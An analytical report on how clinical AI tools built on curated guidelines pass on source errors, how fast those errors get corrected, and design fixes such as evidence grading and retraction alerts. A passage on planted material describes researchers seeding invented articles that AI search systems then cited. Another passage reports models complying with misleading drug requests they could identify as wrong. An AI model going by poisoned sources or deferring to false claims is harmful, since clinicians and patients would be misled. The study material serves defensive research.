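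In the model of a shared source (s = 5%, e = 2%), two systems would both be wrong on 4.6% of questions if their pass-on rate were 96%, and on 1.5% if it were 54%. The choice of language model could matter as much as a threefold change in the guideline's error rate. But these pass-on rates come from tests that used bare assertions about general knowledge. A guideline gives reasons and cites trials, which might lead even Opus 5 to repeat its errors more often. A developer can also override a model's tendency to reject errors by telling it to use only the passages supplied, as in the NICE system.

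Opus 5's resistance also led it to reject many corrections that would have improved its answers. When the researchers told models not to defer to users, the models became less willing to accept trustworthy sources too. If a guideline is right 95% of the time, a model that usually defers to it may well be more accurate than one that usually doesn't.

Ideally a model would resist only the source's mistakes, which it could do if its training included better information. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve models weigh an outside answer against what they already believe. Their trials covered arithmetic, logic and science but not medicine. For a choice between two answers, their formula is

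log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + φ,

where φ is the push from the outside source and w is the weight the model gives its own view. Someone who updated by the rules of probability would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. The table shows the effect for a push of φ = 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

| Model's initial probability for the wrong answer | After the source endorses it, w = 0.4 | After the source endorses it, w = 1 |
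|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 7% |
| 10% | 75% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

With a low weight, a source can overturn an answer to which the model had assigned a probability close to 1. The first row would apply to a mistake that the model's training strongly contradicts. The last row is closer to the case of a popular guideline, whose mistake was probably already in the model's training data. The retrieved passage then reinforces an error the model was already likely to make.

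Models sometimes use an answer even when they can identify it as wrong. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge an outside answer to a problem in one trial and to solve the problem with that answer available in another. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected.

Medical experiments are harder to turn into a pass-on rate. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) comes close to the problem of outdated syntheses by testing how old or inconsistent PubMed abstracts affect a model's answers. But such a test measures accuracy and consistency, and such documents can also lead a model to a wrong answer that none of them contain. An answer may also hide disagreement among experts. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* advises doctors to treat an unhedged answer on a contested topic as a sign that the retrieval system missed the debate.

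Clinical wording may itself make a claim seem more authoritative. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with material that included hospital discharge notes and social media myths. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

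Training can make models more likely to reject false claims. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models had learned enough to identify the mistake, but some complied every time. Prompts that allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts helped, as did further training, and rejection rates became nearly perfect. The same training may not help a model detect a guideline's mistake, which usually looks like accepted knowledge, because the test requests contradicted facts the models had learned well.

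### Errors that AI systems add

A system can also misread a correct source. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about medicines. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart drug, and describes one dose as dangerously high. When asked about managing a miscarriage, OpenEvidence summarised research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a Wisconsin librarians' note on the study, points out that earlier research had largely overlooked inaccurate summaries of sources. Because the questions were selected, the results show that such errors happen, but not how often.

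*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that the platform avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted the papers it cited. It did best on structured questions that a guideline covers. When Lotan and colleagues checked the platform's references, they did not look for misinterpretations of the cited papers.

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to a large set of queries on topics such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures. It found that systems took facts out of context, left out important sources and reinforced patients' misconceptions.

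If grounded products add errors of this kind, general-purpose models might do better. A team at NYU Langone Health reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that general-purpose models did do better. According to JMIR, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 benchmark questions, and three AI models assessed the answers. The scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

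| System | US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | Realistic health conversations (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

heise's *Medicine* confirms that the general-purpose models also did better on a third test, which used real questions from physicians. Both companies criticised the study. OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and serious flaws in the methods, and asked the journal to retract it. The scores are also out of date. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a newer OpenEvidence model, Darwin, became the first to score 100% on MedQA in September 2026.

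The comparison suggests that a curated library did not make up for the products' other weaknesses. It doesn't show that retrieval makes answers worse, because the products may run on weaker language models than their rivals, and the conversation test may penalise products designed to give doctors short, cited answers. Neither the 97.4% nor the later 100% on exam questions shows how a system handles a mistaken guideline.

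### How condensing a source creates errors

People also introduce errors when they shorten a text. In 2014, NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reported on Neuman's study of cardiology recommendations. It wrote that 20% of the recommendations did not reappear in the next guideline and that 9.2% were downgraded or reversed. A reader would naturally add the two figures and conclude that about 29% had been dropped, downgraded or reversed.

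In the study's counts, however, the 20% is the total for both groups, and the societies omitted only 10.8%. The summary attributed the total to the societies alone, which nearly doubled their reported share of omitted recommendations.

The counts make the slip easy to find, but it is almost impossible to spot without them because both percentages are real results of the study. A faithfulness check that compared an answer with the summary would accept the mistaken version and reject the correct one, since the summary doesn't support a figure of 10.8%.

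If an editor makes an error while condensing a trial for a reference work, every system that retrieves the article can repeat it. Other systems may well avoid an error that a language model makes while condensing the article for one doctor. Having fewer steps between the trial and the answer would reduce both kinds of error, but the model would then have to do more of the condensing.

### Can models check a guideline against its trials?

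A model could instead look for errors in the guideline before any doctor relies on it, by reading the trials behind each recommendation and checking whether they support the advice for the patients it covers. For compression stockings, it could have reported that 15 of the 17 trials enrolled surgical patients. It could also have found that the many statin reviews kept pooling the same small trials. This method would not have caught the fictitious data in the DECREASE trials, because the published papers appeared to support the guideline.

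The cardiology study tested an easier task, comparing a single claim with a short passage, and GPT-4.1-mini still raised more false alarms than correct ones. GPT-5.4 did better, confirming 82% of the genuine errors, but it also repeated nearly half of the smaller model's false alarms. Judging whether trials justify a recommendation also requires a view on bias, missing outcomes and how patients value benefits and harms. Experts disagree about these, so it would be unclear whether some of a model's objections were right.

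False alarms would be common even with a good checker, because most recommendations are sound. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a model detects 80% of the wrong ones but also objects to 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 real mistakes and 95 sound recommendations, so only about 30% of its objections would be right. If software changed the guideline automatically after each objection, it could do more harm than good.

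The same list could still be useful to a guideline panel, which would find 40 of the 50 mistakes by re-examining 135 recommendations instead of 1,000. The cardiology study offers some support for this use. Among claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, the internist found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed, compared with 2 of the 89 others. The numbers are small, but disagreement between models seems to be a reasonable guide to where an expert should look. Checking with the models cost less than two cents per answer, so the main expense would be the experts' time.

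## Oversight benefits of curation weighed against a single point of failure

A guideline panel can re-examine 135 doubtful recommendations because it has a finite document and the authority to change it. Nobody could do the same for the open web. With a curated library, a hospital or regulator that oversees an AI system can trace each claim to a source, see which version the system used, hold someone responsible for it and audit the whole set. A correction to one source can also reach every system that uses it.

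### Tracing an answer

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a system designed around these advantages. Its library would record each document's authors, date, version and evidence grade. When a doctor asked a question, the system would retrieve relevant passages, link every claim in its answer to one of them, and have a second model check that the passages supported the claims. It would then log the question, the passages and the answer, with the time and the user. Hospitals would keep the patient data and share only a hash of each log entry, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the entry.

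The system would also log every change to the library, so an investigator could reconstruct what it contained on any day. That would allow something like a product recall. When NICE advised against compression stockings after strokes in 2010, a hospital with such a log could have found every answer that recommended them and warned the doctors who received those answers. Doctors who looked up the old advice in a printed guideline left no such record.

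The log would not have exposed the mistake, because each answer matched its guideline. Alu and Oluwadare acknowledge this "garbage in, garbage out" problem. They have not built the system, but they plan to compare it with an ordinary retrieval system and with no AI in a test with 50 to 60 clinicians.

Their own worked example contains an error of this type. A doctor asks how much fluid to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure, and the system recommends 30 millilitres per kilogram. It cites the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline and labels the advice a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The 2021 guideline made this a weak recommendation, and the strong grade comes from the 2016 edition. A doctor could find the mistake within a minute by opening the guideline, but is unlikely to do so while treating sepsis.

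### Versions, audits and owners

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reports that OpenEvidence changes continuously, which makes tests run at different times hard to compare. A hospital that tested it in March can't assume the results still hold in June. A library released in fixed, dated versions removes part of this uncertainty, though the hospital would also need to know which language model and retrieval program produced each answer. But any errors in a fixed version remain until someone replaces it.

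A curated library can be small enough to read in full. The 300 NICE guidelines in Lewis and colleagues' system contain about 2.9 million words, which one person reading 200 words a minute would finish in about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Checking the advice against research takes far longer. The team that checked four Spanish guidelines sifted through about 350 references for each recommendation. An auditor can therefore look for contradictions and obsolete advice throughout a library, but can verify only a sample of the advice against the trials.

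Auditors can also check every document for the same problem. Alu and Oluwadare propose flagging guidelines whose trials enrolled an unrepresentative mix of patients. They note that Black Americans make up about 13% of the US population but were only 8% of participants in trials of drugs approved in 2020. With a flag, the doctor would know that the evidence may fit a particular patient less well, even if the guideline does not mention it.

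When one group owns a synthesis, it is clear whom to tell about a mistake. Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration both have policies meant to ensure one high-quality review per question, according to Karunananthan and colleagues. These policies save effort, but they leave readers without a second review to compare with the first.

The owner of a synthesis may not act on a report of an error, or may have introduced the error, as with the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. Researchers once e-mailed the people who wrote 86 reviews and guidelines that had relied on retracted trials. A year later, only nine of the 86 had a published notice, letter or retraction.

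### Planted material

Outsiders can insert their own text into an open library. Liu and colleagues invented a concept found nowhere on the web and published articles about it through ordinary accounts on public websites. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI search systems they tested had cited the articles. In a repeat with ten other invented topics, at least one system picked up nine of them. Several systems kept citing the original articles for days after the researchers deleted them.

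Answers were harder to influence on a topic people had already written about. Only three of the ten systems cited the researchers' posts on an existing matter of opinion. Once a system started citing the posts, they appeared in 19% of its answers on average, compared with 63% for posts about the invented concept. Common treatments have a large literature, so planted advice about them might have little effect, whereas a new drug or a rare disease would be more exposed. The study used harmless topics, so it doesn't show how medical advice would fare.

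Strangers cannot add material directly to UpToDate or a NICE guideline, but false material can still enter a curated library through the journals its editors trust. Of the 1,330 retracted trials that Xu and colleagues identified, 172 came from paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale. Editors who select only randomised trials from indexed journals could have let many of these through.

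A shared source is also a more valuable target. Suppose a company that wants to promote a drug has a 1% chance of slipping a false claim into a source that supplies a million answers a month, and a 5% chance with a source that supplies 100,000. It can expect to influence 10,000 answers a month through the first source and 5,000 through the second. The shared source would have to be ten times as hard to corrupt as the smaller one to be no more attractive. Liu and colleagues make the related point that websites cited by several AI search systems deserve special attention because a post there can reach all of them.

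### Who would notice an error

Suppose ten sources cover a question and three of them have the same mistake. Two doctors who use different sources, chosen at random, will get conflicting answers 47% of the time, which warns them that one source may be wrong. If both used the same source, their answers would never conflict, so they would not get that warning.

The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence found that doctors also often ask about subjects outside their own field. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, treats the product as "a consultant, a thought partner", according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. But a system that can use only the guideline couldn't tell Long that the guideline was out of date, as a human consultant who had read a new trial might.

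But a widely used source has more expert readers. Some of the people who ask about heart failure are cardiologists, and one of them may report a mistake that hundreds of other doctors missed. Whether this makes up for the lost disagreement depends on how the owner handles such reports and whether experts can recognise the mistake. In early 2009, for example, a stroke specialist had no better evidence about compression stockings than the panels did.

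### How fast a shared source needs correcting

Suppose, for illustration, that one source supplies a million answers a month on the questions that an error affects. If ten sources supplied 100,000 a month each instead, and three of them contained the error for 24 months, those three would produce 3 × 100,000 × 24 = 7.2 million wrong answers. A single source with the error would produce a million a month, so it would do less harm only if its owner corrected it within 7.2 months.

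Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that users consulted OpenEvidence in nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. A single mistaken recommendation would affect only a small fraction of those encounters, but that could still be many answers. This volume cancels out when comparing a single source with several separate ones. If a share f of the separate sources would contain the error for D months, the single source must correct it within f × D months to produce no more wrong answers than they would.

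This limit assumes that the single source is wrong, which someone choosing between the two arrangements in advance doesn't know. If the single source is no better than the others, it has a 30% chance of containing the error, and correcting it in 24 months gives the same expected total of 7.2 million. If that chance is q, the limit becomes f × D / q.

| Chance that the single source has the error | Time limit for correcting it |
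|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 months |
| 30% | 24 months |
| 15% | 48 months |
| 10% | 72 months |

Choosing a source that is wrong half as often helps a developer as much as getting errors corrected twice as fast.

Much of the 24 months may pass before anyone knows of the error. If a trial exposes it after five years and the three separate sources take another two years to change, they produce 25.2 million wrong answers. A single source with the error produces 60 million, even if its owner corrects it on the day of the trial. But the single source has a 30% chance of containing the error, so its expected total is 18 million. This is fewer than the three sources produce, so fast correction still helps.

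Readers' reports could favour the single source more strongly. Suppose experts can recognise the error and report a fixed share of wrong answers, and each owner acts after the same number of reports. The single source receives reports ten times as fast as each small one. If the small sources take 24 months to reach that number, the single source takes 2.4 months and produces 2.4 million wrong answers instead of 7.2 million.

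### Correction times in practice

Real corrections usually take longer than 7.2 months.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CLOTS 1 trial of compression stockings | NICE withdraws its draft advice | 8 months |
| CLOTS 1 trial | Scottish guideline advises against stockings | 12 months |
| Publication of a randomised trial that was later retracted | Retraction | Median 21.3 months |
| Someone raises a concern about a trial | First correction by the journal | Median 22.1 months |
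| European heart failure guideline without SGLT2 inhibitors | Updated guideline recommends them | About 2 years |
| One version of a NICE guideline | The next version | Median 7.2 years |

Xu and colleagues report the two medians for trials, the second taken from earlier research. A quarter of the retractions took more than seven years. The average time to retraction is about 34 months, and it can exceed a decade for authors with many retractions, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. After a retraction, the reviews and guidelines that used the trial are seldom corrected. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* gives the example of a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial on COVID-19 that still cited a study, without a correction, more than a year after the journal had retracted the study.

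These delays affect separate sources too, and neglected ones can take much longer than 24 months to correct. Skyscape's page on statins before heart surgery still relied on a Cochrane review ten years after the review was withdrawn, while NICE's delay on compression stockings was only eight months. If the three mistaken sources in the illustration took ten years to correct, they would produce 36 million wrong answers, and the owner of the single source would have 36 months to correct it before it produced as many.

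A well-maintained shared source can do less harm than a scattered, unmaintained collection, even when the shared source is wrong. It would need to be wrong less often to do less harm than ten well-maintained sources.

### Designs that weaken the common failure

Developers can keep a curated library and still make its errors less likely to affect everyone. In the shared-source model, a design can reduce the share of questions the source gets wrong (s), the chance that a system passes the error on (t), or the time to correction. Some designs leave the answer wrong but make a doctor less likely to act on it.

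| Design | What it could reduce | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guideline based on different trials | t | Licences, and few suitable guidelines | No test in an AI system |
| Reporting disagreement | Reliance on wrong answers | Doctors' time | No test of whether doctors resolve it correctly |
| Grade and date with each answer | Reliance on wrong answers | Doctors' time, false reassurance | Products exist, with little validation |
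| Retrieving the underlying trials | t | More misreadings by the model | Tests of easier tasks only |
| Continuously updated guidelines | Correction time, and so s | Permanent staff and software | In use for stroke and COVID-19 |
| Retraction alerts | Correction time | Re-analysis of affected reviews | Alerting authors achieved little |
| Excluding panels with conflicts of interest | s | Fewer guidelines | Comparisons of guidelines only |

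#### A second guideline, and reporting disagreement

A second guideline helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two guidelines give yes-or-no advice and each is wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and they conflict on 9.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1% and they conflict on only 3.8%. In the second case, a doctor gets no warning on most of the questions where the first guideline is wrong.

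Developers should therefore choose the second guideline for its evidence instead of its reputation. They could look for one that shares few trials with the first, ideally from a panel in a different specialty, but often there won't be one. Before CLOTS 1, any panel advising on compression stockings after a stroke would have had to extrapolate from surgical patients or admit that it didn't know.

The system also has to report the conflict. If it silently chooses one guideline or blends the two, the doctor learns nothing from the second. A useful report would include what each panel advises and why they differ, for example because one panel had seen a later trial. Even then, reporting 9.5% of answers as disputed would take time, and doctors might begin to ignore the reports. A developer could start by reporting conflicts over decisions where a wrong choice does serious harm.

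Using a wider variety of sources may make answers worse. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that AI search systems could limit how much any one website contributes. They warn that this may hurt answers to narrow questions for which a specialised source is best.

#### Showing the grade and date

OpenEvidence began grading the evidence behind its answers in July 2026 with a feature called EvidenceGrade. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the feature first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. An A can mean randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, or current guidelines with strong recommendations. A B means evidence with notable limitations, such as small samples. A C usually means narrative reviews or expert opinion,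 and a D means case reports or laboratory evidence. The feature gives a U when it cannot assign a grade.

These grades would probably have warned doctors about some past errors. EvidenceGrade's grades depend partly on how directly the evidence applies to the question, so the advice on compression stockings, most of which rested on trials in surgical patients, might have received a lower grade. There would have been no reason to mark down the 2009 advice on beta-blockers before surgery, because the fictitious trial data looked genuine. The grade for a strong recommendation based only on expert opinion is harder to predict, because the guideline could justify an A but the opinion behind it would justify a C.

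BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors, says that GRADE, the scheme behind OpenEvidence's evidence-rating feature, "cannot be implemented mechanically". Two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. When a single program does all the rating, that disagreement disappears, and the program becomes another single point of failure. In July 2026, 915,000 US clinicians were using OpenEvidence. Samuel Finlayson, who helped lead work on the feature, called it "a starting point" that would improve with clinicians' help.

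OpenEvidence does not appear to have published a comparison of EvidenceGrade's grades with expert grades. One test would be to run EvidenceGrade on questions that Cochrane has already graded. A slower but more informative test would check whether advice graded C or D is later reversed more often than advice graded A. The first test would not cover the questions for which EvidenceGrade may be most useful. Pennic (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that it extends grading to thousands of everyday questions that no formal appraisal has covered. On those questions, EvidenceGrade has no expert panel's mistake to repeat, but doctors have no expert grade to compare it with.

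*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) takes a stricter approach, answering questions about diabetes from one document, the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care. It finds the relevant section, puts formal recommendations ahead of tables and explanatory text, and shows the number and grade of each recommendation it uses. It declines to answer if the section does not contain enough evidence. On 30 test questions, 19 answers were fully correct, ten were correct but incomplete, and one was wrong.

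The paper's demonstration includes a serious error. A doctor describes a man whose fasting blood glucose is 130 mg/dL, and ClinicBot answers that this indicates prediabetes. The recommendation it cites gives a range of 100 to 125 for prediabetes, and 126 or above is in the diabetes range. ClinicBot checks that any threshold in its answer exactly matches the guideline, but that check can't detect when a patient's value is placed in the wrong range. The doctor can catch the error by reading the cited evidence below the answer.

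ClinicBot's strict grounding probably also raises t. The model is not allowed to use medical knowledge from outside the guideline, so it cannot correct a mistaken recommendation. The grade is the only warning the doctor would get. Showing the date when the panel last searched for evidence would add another warning. The publication date is less useful for this because it can be years later.

Too many warnings could slow doctors down. Alu and Oluwadare propose showing a short recommendation with its strongest citations first and letting the doctor open the remaining evidence when needed. This saves time on routine questions, but it relies on doctors to know when to look further.

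#### Retrieving the underlying trials

Reading the trials as well as the guideline would lower t where a panel had gone beyond its evidence, but not where the trial data were fabricated. It would also give the model more text to misread. In the earlier worked example, cutting t from 90% to 50% reduced each system's error rate from 6.4% to 4.4%. If the extra reading also raised e, the rate of other errors, from 2% to just over 4%, that gain would disappear.

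Developers could limit this risk by using the model only to check guidelines in advance, with an expert reviewing its objections. This would be somewhat slower, but a false alarm from the model would not change anyone's treatment.

#### Continuously updated guidelines

Panels that produce "living" guidelines search for new studies frequently, often monthly, and update individual recommendations instead of waiting to revise the whole document. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* evaluates a programme of this kind at Australia's Stroke Foundation, which began working with Cochrane Australia in 2017. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports searches every three months for living stroke guidelines and daily searches for COVID-19 guidelines at the height of the pandemic. Besides new trials, McFarlane and colleagues list changes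 in the law, safety warnings and the withdrawal of a drug from the market as reasons for an update.

Most guideline committees recommend a review within five years. If trials appear at a steady rate, a panel that revises its guideline every five years starts the next revision an average of two and a half years after a trial appears. A panel that searches every three months finds the trial after about six weeks on average. Either panel then needs time to appraise the trial and agree on new advice.

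Living guidelines need software and a permanent team of librarians, methodologists and analysts. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* reports that its panel would have preferred a living guideline but lacked sustained funding. The panel instead planned to update only the questions with significant new data, within two years. The cost may be lower in fields with few new trials. The European and North American societies for paediatric gastroenterology recommend considering a living guideline for constipation in children, and note that relatively few trials appear each year.

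The stroke and COVID-19 programmes show that panels can work this way, but they don't show how many wrong answers this would prevent in an AI system. Faster updates also bring in bad changes faster, as happened with the CDC's page. Panels can limit this by agreeing in advance on what justifies a change.

#### Retraction alerts and integrity checks

Developers can easily automate retraction alerts, because software can query the Retraction Watch database directly. They don't have to wait for reviewers to correct the affected reviews. If a library records which reviews used each trial and which guidelines used each review, one retraction can trigger a warning on every affected recommendation. Xu and colleagues found that each retracted trial included in at least one meta-analysis affected about 13 meta-analyses on average, across roughly three reviews.

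Most of those warnings would concern results that hold up, since removing the retracted trials changed the direction or statistical significance of about 21% of the meta-analyses. The system could recalculate the simplest meta-analyses itself and refer the others to an editor. None of this shortens the wait for the retraction, which is often the longest part of the delay.

Reviewers can lower s by screening trials before they pool them. INSPECT-SR is a Cochrane-supported set of 21 checks for signs that a trial may be unreliable. A similar screen excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials from a Cochrane review of ivermectin for COVID-19 and changed the conclusions, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. The checks take a lot of work, can wrongly cast doubt on honest researchers, and may miss invented data that look plausible.

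#### Excluding panels with conflicts of interest

Excluding guidelines written by panels with conflicts of interest might lower s slightly, though the evidence that financial ties change recommendations is uncertain. It would also greatly reduce coverage. Excluding every guideline with an author who disclosed a tie would have left only three of the 13 diabetes guidelines that Norris and colleagues compared. It would also have favoured panels that failed to disclose their ties.

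A developer could instead keep every guideline, show the share of authors with conflicts of interest, and prefer the guideline with the smaller share when two of similar quality disagree. That would preserve coverage and use the conflict-of-interest data where it could change the answer. Researchers could test the rule on past pairs of guidelines that disagreed by counting how often later trials supported the one it chose.
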